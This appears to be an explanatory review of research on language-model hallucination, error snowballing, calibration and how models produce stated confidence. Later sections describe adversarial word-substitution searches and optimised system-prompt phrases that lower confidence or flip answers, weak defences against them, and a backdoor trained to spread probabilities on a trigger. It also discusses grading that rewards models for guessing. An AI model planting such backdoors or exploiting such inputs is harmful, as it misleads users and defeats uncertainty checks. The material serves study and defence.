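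The title is too bleak, though. In the smallest model, about 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, and the ratio implies about 80% after an unsupported one. In the largest model, the figures are about 29% and 50%. The largest model was more accurate in both cases, but a mistake had a larger effect on its next claim.

Topic difficulty could explain part of this effect, since a model that gets one detail of an obscure subject wrong will probably get others wrong too. Chakrabarti found the effect even in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because some parts of an answer can be harder than others.

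He also used a stronger model during generation to reduce the weight of tokens where the two models' disagreement was unusual. This cut later unsupported claims by 35 to 74%. But the stronger model may have steered the weaker one away from false details, so the intervention doesn't isolate the effect of snowballing.

His measurements of uncertainty bear more directly on confident wording. Token entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within a single token. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run, falling from 0.255 to 0.167 in the 8-billion-parameter model. So the later errors in a chain look more certain than the first, and a detector based on disagreement among samples is more likely to miss them. The study didn't score the wording, but if the model has little uncertainty by then,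 it is unlikely to hedge.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that training often strengthens these tendencies, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is $q$, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

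Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. If one model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores about 64, so the second ranks higher despite giving about 36 wrong answers.

A penalty of $L$ points for each error changes the expected score of an answer to

$$q - L(1 - q)$$

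which is above zero only if $q > L/(1+L)$. These are the expected scores at several penalties, and abstaining always scores zero:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer and 1 point for a right one, for example, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

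*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later article in Nature, tests the effect of scoring. It notes that OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outscored GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained.

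They also tried a simple safeguard on four reasoning models from 2025. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, abstaining if they did not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives these scores before and after adding the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
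| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Judging by the numbers, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected the safeguard.

#### Objections to the argument

The experiment shows which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but not that scoring rules caused the behaviour of existing models. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different rules. Developers can reduce guessing without waiting for benchmarks to change, as Google did between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

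Incentives are only part of the problem. When told about the penalties for wrong answers, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. They either misjudged their chance of being right or failed to act on it.

Chakrabarti objects to the other half of the theory, which concerns the initial training. Kalai and colleagues show that after this training, a base model will make errors on facts with no learnable pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Chakrabarti replies that a knowledge gap can't explain why models invent things about facts they know, why one invention makes another more likely, or why a change in a model's internal representations can reduce hallucination with the same data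 and number of parameters. These are good reasons to look for further causes, but they don't refute the theory, which only sets a minimum number of errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also points out that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a model can abstain.

The main limitation of Kalai and colleagues' argument here is that it concerns whether a model answers, not how it words the answer. A grader who accepts "1961" will probably also accept "I think it was 1961". If so, right-or-wrong grading gives no reason to drop the hedge, and something else must explain the confident wording. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover hedging or other ways of signalling doubt.

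### What raters reward

Human preferences may explain why the wording stays confident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. If raters like assertive answers and can't easily check them, the model will learn to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, but it supports this with an argument about incentives rather than data on raters' choices.

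A direct test would show raters the same answers with and without hedges, some correct and some wrong, and record which version they chose. If they preferred the unhedged version even when the answer was wrong, the explanation would be much stronger. How often they checked the facts would also matter, because a rater who spots a confident error may penalize it more than a hedged one. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce some hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

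### Calibration after post-training

Post-training, meaning all the stages after the initial training on text, also changes the probabilities a model gives to words. In the best-known example, from 2023, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer letters on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Initial training favours calibrated probabilities because it minimises the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence favours one that turns out to be right 70% of the time. Averaged over many such questions, the loss is 0.61 if the model gives the favoured answer the calibrated probability of 0.7, and 0.76 if it gives 0.9.

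Now suppose training samples an answer and gives one point if it is right. The average reward is 0.58 if the model gives the favoured answer with probability 0.7, 0.66 at 0.9 and 0.70 at 1. The model does best by always giving the favoured answer, even though the evidence for it is no stronger. Post-training usually includes some pressure to stay close to the original model, which limits this effect.

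The same calculation would apply to learning from raters if they reward the answer that is usually right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that instruction tuning raised confidence without consistently raising accuracy, which fits this. But the GPT-4 result concerns answer letters, which have no tone to measure. A model could learn to hedge or to sound certain whether or not its probabilities stay calibrated.

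## How a model produces a confidence number

A model that answers without hedging may still give a low number when someone asks how sure it is, because it produces that number separately from the answer. Kumaran and colleagues studied whether the model evaluates its answer only when asked for the number, or does so earlier and stores the result. They also studied whether the number repeats the probability of the answer's tokens or depends on something else.

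The main model tested, Gemma 3 27B, has 62 layers and answered 77.4% of a large set of TriviaQA questions correctly. Its stated confidence was reasonably informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### Before or after the request

Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about when a model evaluates its answer. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model does so only when asked for a rating, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer without being asked, stores the result in its activations, and simply retrieves it when asked for a rating.

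The prompt starts with the question, the answer that the model gave earlier, and a newline. Instructions then list ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with "Confidence:", and the model's next token begins one of the classes. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at the newline contain nothing from the instructions. A confidence signal at the newline must therefore have formed before the model processed the request for its confidence.

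The design's one weakness is that the prompt opens by telling the model it will see a question and its own earlier answer, which may lead it to evaluate that answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the signal exists before the request than that it forms during ordinary answering.

### Four positions

The researchers changed the model's activations at several positions in the prompt using three methods: steering them, restoring the original activations after corrupting the answer, and replacing them with an average over many questions.

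| Position | Steering | Restoring after corruption | Replacing with an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Newline after the answer | Strong, peaking at layers 21–25 | Partial, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption |
| Next token after the newline | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Final colon, after "Confidence" | Strong, peaking at layers 30–35 | Nearly complete, after layer 30 | Partial disruption |

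The steering direction came from 25 questions that the model rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance". The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The two main pushes were 6% and 15% of the length of the activation vector, much smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used to make models decline. The stronger push took activations slightly outside their natural range, according to Kumaran and colleagues' own figures, although they say their interventions stayed within it. But the same push moved activations at the next token just as far and had no effect there, so general damage probably doesn't explain the effect.

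Restoring the newline's activations at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the confidence lost to the corruption. Restoring those at the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but this result is less informative because the model produces the rating directly from the activations there.

The newline might contain information about the answer itself, with confidence as a by-product. To test this, the researchers moved the newline's activations from one question to another. Activations from a question with a low confidence rating lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings also brought in content from a different answer, but they shifted the rating less. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because the swapped activations all came from normal runs of the model.

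### The route to the final colon

The researchers then used a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. They blocked attention between chosen positions in 12 layers at a time and counted how often the digit changed.

| Blocked path | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control | None |
| Newline to answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
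| Final colon to newline | About 21% | 30–36 |

As cached retrieval predicts, the newline reads from the answer in earlier layers, and the final colon reads from the newline in later layers. The final colon seems to depend little on the question and answer directly.

With the longer prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the newline had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information passed through other tokens in the instructions, which are more than a hundred tokens long. In another test with this prompt, they stopped every later token from attending to the answer, which changed 70% of ratings. When they let only the newline attend to it, 40% still changed. The newline therefore carries much, but not all, of the information, and the researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway.

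They found broadly the same pattern in Qwen2.5 7B and on two other question sets. Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, was a partial exception. Restoring and swapping the newline's activations worked as before, but replacing them with an average had no effect. Probes could also predict the rating from the end of the reasoning trace, so the signal may have reached the final colon from there instead.

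### More than token probability

To find out what the signal contains, the researchers tried to predict each rating from two sources. One was a set of six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the minimum. The other was the activations at the newline. The share of variance that only the activations explain is

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

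Token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in the confidence ratings, and adding the activations at layer 40 explained another 38%. A separate analysis of the newline's activations alone explained about 75%, so the exact share depends on how the researchers fitted the regression. Either way, stated confidence reflects much more than token probability. The null results at the colon before the answer also support this, because the activations there produce the answer's first token.

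Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The evidence for a separate evaluation is good, but it doesn't show that this evaluation is more accurate than token probability. The average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. The extra 38% helps predict the rating, but some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

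### Measuring the pull towards high numbers

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the model components that make stated confidence too high. The study used the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 on PopQA, MMLU and NQ-Open. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

Because many different numbers express high confidence, the researchers compared two groups of them:

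$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_{c_1}(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_{c_1}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains the numbers 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $\mathcal{L}$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. $c_1$ is the first token of number $c$, and $z$ is that token's logit at the end of prompt $x$. On PopQA, $L$ was 4.79 for Llama, which makes a typical high number about 120 times as probable as a typical low one. For Qwen, $L$ was 10.05, which makes a typical high number about 23,000 times as probable.

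They then took wrong answers and built a second version of each prompt, with the true answer in place of the model's own. Everything else stayed the same. The effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = L(\text{true answer}) - L(\text{model's wrong answer})$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong answer. Across wrong answers, $\Delta$ correlated strongly with the change in the model's stated confidence (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

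The researchers searched for the circuit only in cases where $\Delta$ was strongly negative. They excluded cases where the true answer raised confidence because opposite effects would cancel out in the average. This is a sensible way to isolate a mechanism, but the resulting circuit describes a selected group of errors. When they repeated the search on cases where the true answer raised confidence, none of the ten highest-ranked components matched the original ten.

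In a control experiment, replacing the model's answer with a different but plausible wrong one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the true answer did. In the selected cases, then, the circuit seems to raise confidence in the answer the model chose, whether or not that answer is correct.

### The circuit of 3,000 edges

An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another component's input. Qwen has 527,743 possible edges and Llama has 693,267. Testing each one separately would be slow, so Zhao and colleagues estimated their effects:

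$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_b}\bigg|_{x_k} \cdot \big(\text{out}_a(\text{wrong}) - \text{out}_a(\text{true})\big)$$

The bracket is the difference in component $a$'s output between the two prompts. The derivative is the sensitivity of $L$ to component $b$'s input, averaged over $m = 5$ points between the two prompts. If the output differs by 0.5 and the average sensitivity is 2, the edge scores 1.

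The 3,000 highest-scoring edges are less than 0.6% of the total in either model. Keeping only a few thousand edges preserved most of the difference between the two prompts, over 70% with 2,000 to 3,000 edges and over 85% with more. Removing the top 3,000 had the opposite effect:

| Model and questions | $L$ before | Drop after removal | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 10.05 | 7.92 | 78.8% |
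| Qwen, NQ-Open | 9.68 | 7.25 | 74.9% |
| Llama, PopQA | 4.79 | 3.56 | 74.3% |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 4.55 | 3.37 | 74.1% |

High numbers remained more probable than low ones even without the circuit. On PopQA, the remaining odds were about 8 to 1 for Qwen and 3 to 1 for Llama. Removing the circuit lowered Qwen's $L$ on PopQA about as much as replacing the model's answer with the true one, which lowered it by 7.07 on average.

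In Qwen, the most important components were MLP layers in the last third of the model. In Llama, they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 of 28 and several later MLP layers. Within each model, at least eight of the ten highest-ranked components stayed the same across question sets. When the researchers reworded the request for a rating, six to eight of Qwen's top ten stayed the same.

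On the same Qwen cases, the circuit and the one that produced the answers had only three of their ten highest-ranked components in common. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model rates its answer by a partly separate process.

### Checking the calibration gain

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence by changing the ten highest-ranked components in two ways. Mean ablation replaced each component's activation with its average over the prompts with true answers. Steering subtracted the component's average difference in activation between the prompts with wrong answers and those with true ones, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. They applied each method to every question, including those the model had answered correctly.

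Llama's ECE on PopQA fell from 0.570 to 0.018 with mean ablation, and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. These look like large improvements, but a model could achieve something similar by giving the same low number every time. If its accuracy is $a$ and it always states $c$, its ECE is $|c - a|$ and its Brier score is

$$B = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and a Brier score of 0.160.

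The scores before the intervention suggest that Llama's accuracy was close to this. If its original confidence numbers hardly varied, then $0.495 = a(1-a) + 0.570^2$, which gives an accuracy of about 22%. The last row of the table uses that estimate.

| Llama on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.020 | 0.161 |
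| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Always stating 22% | about 0 | about 0.17 |

Mean ablation was therefore only slightly better than a constant, and no better if the true accuracy was 20%. The estimate is rough because any variation in the original numbers would change it.

Raising the steering strength from $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.6 improved calibration but worsened the Brier score. Accuracy was the same at both strengths, so the confidence numbers must have become less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. The stronger steering probably produced the lowest ECE in the table by lowering nearly all the numbers together.

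A model that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. On MMLU, the best score after steering was 0.242 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so Llama barely beat that constant and Qwen did worse.

Platt scaling, a simpler correction, uses questions with known answers to fit a smooth curve that converts stated numbers into probabilities. It lowered ECE more than the best steering did in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues published, to 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. They present steering as evidence about the mechanism, not as a better way to calibrate. It confirms that these components affect the stated number, but it doesn't show that the model became better at recognising its errors.

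### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A confidence signal matters more if the model also acts on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do this, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to choose an answer. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The new prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

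GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted whether it would abstain much better than question difficulty did. A 10-percentage-point increase in calibrated answer probability was associated with a drop of about 12 points in the chance of abstaining. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its first-round confidence was about 77%.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

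This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The researchers built it by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than the abstention option with questions where the gap was small. That comparison could also produce a direction that simply favours or disfavours the abstention option.

They also report that 67% of the effect passed through a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering. That figure adds little, because they measured the shift as the change in the same gap. The model always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the gap was below zero. A direction built from the first round, before the model could abstain, would give a stricter test.

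The signal behind these decisions was also a poor predictor of whether an answer was right. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The additional answers were right about half the time, so the questions it had declined were only slightly harder for it. Wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions. Anything that raises this signal can therefore produce many more errors, even if the model has lost no knowledge.

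Stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. This was true of all four models in the main analysis, which also included a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek and an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Whether the models abstain therefore seems to depend on more than answer probability. Stated confidence and answer probability had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at identifying right answers. This evidence is correlational, because the steering experiment didn't change stated confidence separately.

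### Small models that are always sure

In many small models, stated confidence hardly varies. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 TriviaQA questions and told them to add a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the numbers were 95 or higher. In more than 500 replies, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a number below 50.

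The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower confidence numbers tended to go with wrong answers. But neither a threshold nor later rescaling can separate answers that have the same number.

Cacioli also tried asking for one of ten verbal confidence classes. Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The prompt is the likely cause. Cacioli told the models to rate "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, before they had given an answer, so many replies may have contained a class and no answer. Kumaran and colleagues used almost the same ten classes without this problem, but they included the answer in the prompt before asking for a rating.

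A second study by the same researcher, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), compared the stated numbers with internal signals in Gemma 3 4B. At the start, 97.7% of the numbers were at the ceiling. These are the AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Signal in Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy at the first token | 0.701 |
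| Weakest probe (first layer) | 0.619 |
| Strongest probe (middle layer, last token of the answer) | 0.837 |
| Stated confidence after retraining | 0.774 |

The activations contained much more information about correctness than the stated number did. To get the model to report this information, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to give a number based on how many were correct. The planned version of the experiment failed because it left out questions where the most common answer was wrong. Almost all the remaining training targets were high, so the model had few examples of when to give a low number, and its AUROC fell to 0.509.

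The 0.774 comes from a second attempt that included all the questions. Cacioli decided on this change after seeing the first result, so the new result needs replication. The retrained model gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and on 22% of those it rated 5%. Its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. A control model trained on shuffled numbers stayed at chance, which suggests that the real one had learned something about when it was likely to be right.

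Small models also give inconsistent confidence ratings when the format changes. Ghosh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models and found that 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with the models' ratings on a five-word scale, and −0.07 with their choice to answer or pass. The five-word ratings correlated slightly better with that choice, at 0.25.

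### Whether the findings conflict

These studies found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence came from an internal evaluation of its answer, while models of up to 9 billion parameters often gave nearly the same number regardless of the answer.

Size may explain part of the difference, but the prompt matters too. Qwen2.5 7B was tested in both kinds of study. When Cacioli asked it for an answer and a percentage in one reply, it nearly always gave a very high number. When Kumaran and colleagues showed it its own answer and asked for a confidence class, its ratings were moderate enough that the researchers took their high-confidence examples from "Likely", the class for 60 to 70%. Its AUROC was still only 0.65, so the more varied ratings weren't much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

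The internal findings are also compatible. A stated number could combine a fixed bias toward high numbers with a weaker signal about the particular answer. If the bias is strong enough, the model will output "95" regardless of the signal, but a probe can still read the signal from the activations. This would fit Cacioli's results.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that their circuit may impose a preference for high numbers. Their method isn't suited to finding one, because it scores each edge by the difference between two prompts, and a component that raises high numbers equally in both would score zero. Their circuit is more likely to be the part of the computation that depends on which answer the model is rating.

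That part could overlap with the route in Gemma 3 27B. Llama's two important attention heads are about halfway through its layers, and so is the step in Gemma where information moves from the newline to the final colon. The heads might also carry a stored evaluation to the position where the number begins. Zhao and colleagues intervened on components only at that position, so their results don't show where the evaluation forms. Recording which tokens the two heads attend to would be a simple first test.

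Steering at the last token before the answer also had different effects in the two studies by Kumaran and colleagues. It had no effect on stated confidence in one study and a large effect on abstention in the other. The tasks explain this fairly well. In the abstention study, the model had already read all the options and was about to choose one, while in the other study it had not yet produced the answer it would later rate. The position of the signal is also a reason to distinguish a stated number from hedged wording, because Ji and colleagues found their direction for expressed uncertainty at the end of the question, before the model had produced any answer.

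### Misleading inputs

None of these experiments added a false premise, a planted falsehood or pressure from a user. The closest they came was using SimpleQA, a set of questions that Ghosh and colleagues describe as adversarially constructed. Both their study and the one on abstention used it. Its questions are difficult for models, but neither study compared them with versions that had misleading text added or removed.

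In their work on stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues note that they didn't test whether an instruction to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly" changes the signal at the newline, or only how the model turns that signal into a rating at the final colon. The same question applies to misleading inputs, including attacks that aim to change the stated number.

A planted falsehood might make the wrong answer seem to fit the question, which would raise the signal at the newline. Or the signal might stay low while the rest of the prompt pushes the model towards a high number. A researcher could use the swap experiment to tell which happens, copying the newline's activations from a prompt with the falsehood into one without it and keeping the same wrong answer in both. If the rating rose, the falsehood had changed the evaluation. If it didn't, the change probably happened later, and a probe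 at the newline might still detect the error.

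## Searching for inputs that change confidence

An automated search for misleading wording tries small edits, such as a synonym or a typo, and keeps those that move a score in the desired direction. A filter rejects edits that change the meaning too much. The search may produce an odd-looking question that nobody trying to mislead the model would have thought to write.

The inputs a search finds depend on the score it uses. Earlier searches often used the probabilities of the possible answers, but many commercial models return only text. Stated confidence is a convenient substitute because anyone can ask the model for it. The two main studies that use it both search for wording that makes the model less confident.

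### From lower confidence to a wrong answer

Lowering confidence in the right answer can change the model's answer because probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the right answer loses goes to the other answers. Suppose the right answer to a four-choice question has a probability of 0.70 and the most likely wrong answer has 0.20. One edit might change these to 0.52 and 0.33. The model still gives the right answer, but the narrower gap shows that the search is getting closer to changing it. If the next edit gives 0.38 and 0.42, the model switches to the wrong answer. That answer has a probability of only 0.42, so a search that stops at the first switch may find wrong answers that the model gives with low confidence.

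Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, used the model's stated confidence to guide the search. They asked the model for several guesses and a confidence word for each, then combined these into a score for each possible label. They replaced words in the input with synonyms and kept the replacements that lowered the current label's score. The table compares this method with the best of three earlier methods, none of which used a confidence score.

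| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers flipped | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Film reviews | Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| News topics | Llama 3 8B | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| News topics | Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions | Llama 3 8B | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
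| Yes-or-no questions | Mistral 7B | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

The new search did best in all six cases, which is good evidence that a falling score contains information about how close a model is to changing its answer. Formento and colleagues expect the attack to get stronger as models become better calibrated, but these results don't show that. Llama's score separated right answers from wrong ones best on film reviews (AUROC 0.97), where the fewest answers flipped, and worst on yes-or-no questions (0.66), where the most flipped. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was only about 60%, so many of the right answers were probably close to guesses.

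### Lowering stated confidence

The broadest study is *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025). It mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with some further tests on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several steps), with 200 from each in the main tests. The models gave an answer and a confidence percentage in four ways: immediately, after reasoning, with a rating for each step, or with the confidence averaged over several samples.

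The researchers considered three places where an attacker might change the text: the user's question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a worked example. Four of their searches edited existing words. Two others built a reusable phrase to add to the system prompt, one from unrelated words and one from natural sentences.

These are the results on StrategyQA for a search that replaced, swapped or removed words in the user's question:

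| Model | Confidence after reasoning | Correct answers changed | Confidence from rated steps | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4 → 86.1 | 28.7% | 83.6 → 67.4 | 36.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1 → 91.6 | 29.5% | 85.5 → 66.9 | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.8 → 90.9 | 28.8% | 82.5 → 68.1 | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 → 83.8 | 38.6% | 80.1 → 64.9 | 31.8% |

Confidence calculated from step ratings fell more, perhaps partly because the researchers combined the ratings with a geometric mean, which one low rating can lower a lot. For example, ratings of 90, 90 and 20 have an ordinary average of 67 but a geometric mean of 55.

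Obadinma and Zhu report reductions of up to 30% in average confidence, which matches the 29.5-percentage-point drop that a reusable phrase caused in Llama 3 8B. In one case, edits to the system prompt lowered the same model's average even more, from 92.4 to 51.8. Most effects were much smaller. For example, the word-editing search lowered average confidence by 7.6 points across the two main models when it edited the user's question.

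The searches accepted only edits that lowered stated confidence, so these results are no evidence that adversarial inputs generally raise it.

### What the changed answers mean

The same word-editing search changed 42% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones on average. Wrong answers probably changed more often because the model was less sure of them. On true-or-false questions, changing a wrong answer makes it right. Judging by the percentages, GPT-3.5 with reasoning changed 43 of its 146 right answers on StrategyQA and 46 of its 54 wrong ones. If each change was to the other option, it ended up with three more right answers. The search is good at finding questions on which a model is unstable, but its edits don't always make the model less accurate.

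The study also reports that some attacks changed 100% of the correct answers. One of these results covers only seven answers, because the percentages imply that Llama 3 8B got 7 of 200 TruthfulQA questions right after reasoning. Guessing among four options would get about 50 right. The score may be so low partly because the researchers recorded unreadable replies as "none of the above".

A control experiment helps to separate the effect of the search from the effect of adding any text at all. The researchers added random words about confidence to the system prompt and compared them with the phrases that their searches had found. The table shows averages over all question sets and ways of asking:

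| Text added | Llama 3 8B: fall in confidence | Llama 3 8B: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
| Unrelated words found by search | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Natural sentences found by search | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

The search clearly affected confidence, but it had much less effect on the answers, because random words changed 45.2% of Llama's correct answers even without a search. Natural sentences changed far fewer, so jumbled words in the instructions may be enough to disrupt this model.

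It is unclear how the unrelated words found by the search lower the confidence rating, because the study measured outputs and not activations. The search drew on a vocabulary related to uncertainty, so the model might treat the words as an instruction to be less confident. But random words about confidence had almost no effect on the average rating, so the topic alone can't explain the drop. A simple first test would keep the answer fixed, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their study of stated confidence, and add the optimised words. If the rating still fell, the words would be affecting the rating itself and not just the choice of answer. Patching could then show where in the model this happens.

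Stated confidence was otherwise hard to change. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from questions, starting with the most important, the models' answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even with most of the text gone. We might expect this from models that nearly always state high confidence.

### Defences

The researchers tested several defences against the natural-sentence phrases on Llama 3 8B. Two of them alter the prompt before it reaches the model, on the assumption that an optimised phrase depends on its exact wording. One paraphrases the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to it.

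Paraphrasing changed stated confidence on 34 to 92% of prompts that contained no attack, and SmoothLLM did so on 71.5 to 100%. Paraphrasing could also make an attack worse. On MedMCQA, when the model answered immediately, the attack phrase lowered average confidence by 0.9 points on its own and by 34.5 points with paraphrasing. The larger fall may have occurred because paraphrasing garbled the request for a confidence number, since the researchers counted a missing number as 25% on four-choice questions.

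They also tried two filters, one that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability and a tool called LLM-Guard. In most cases, both let through more than half of the prompts that had lowered confidence.

Asking for the answer first and the confidence rating in a separate step did not help much either. Llama 3 8B's average confidence still fell by 8.6 points in a test of the four searches that edit words or characters.

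### Attacks on answer probability

An attacker can also target the probabilities directly. In an early example, *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model's weights and later activates with a trigger in the prompt. This requires control of the model's training, so it is a different threat from searching over prompts.

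The backdoor spread probability almost evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question when the trigger was present, but kept the original answer on top. For example, if the top option of six has a probability of 0.20 and the others have 0.16 each, the entropy is almost at its maximum of 2.58 bits, yet greedy decoding still picks the same answer. A program that checks entropy would reject this answer, though someone who reads only the answer would notice no change.

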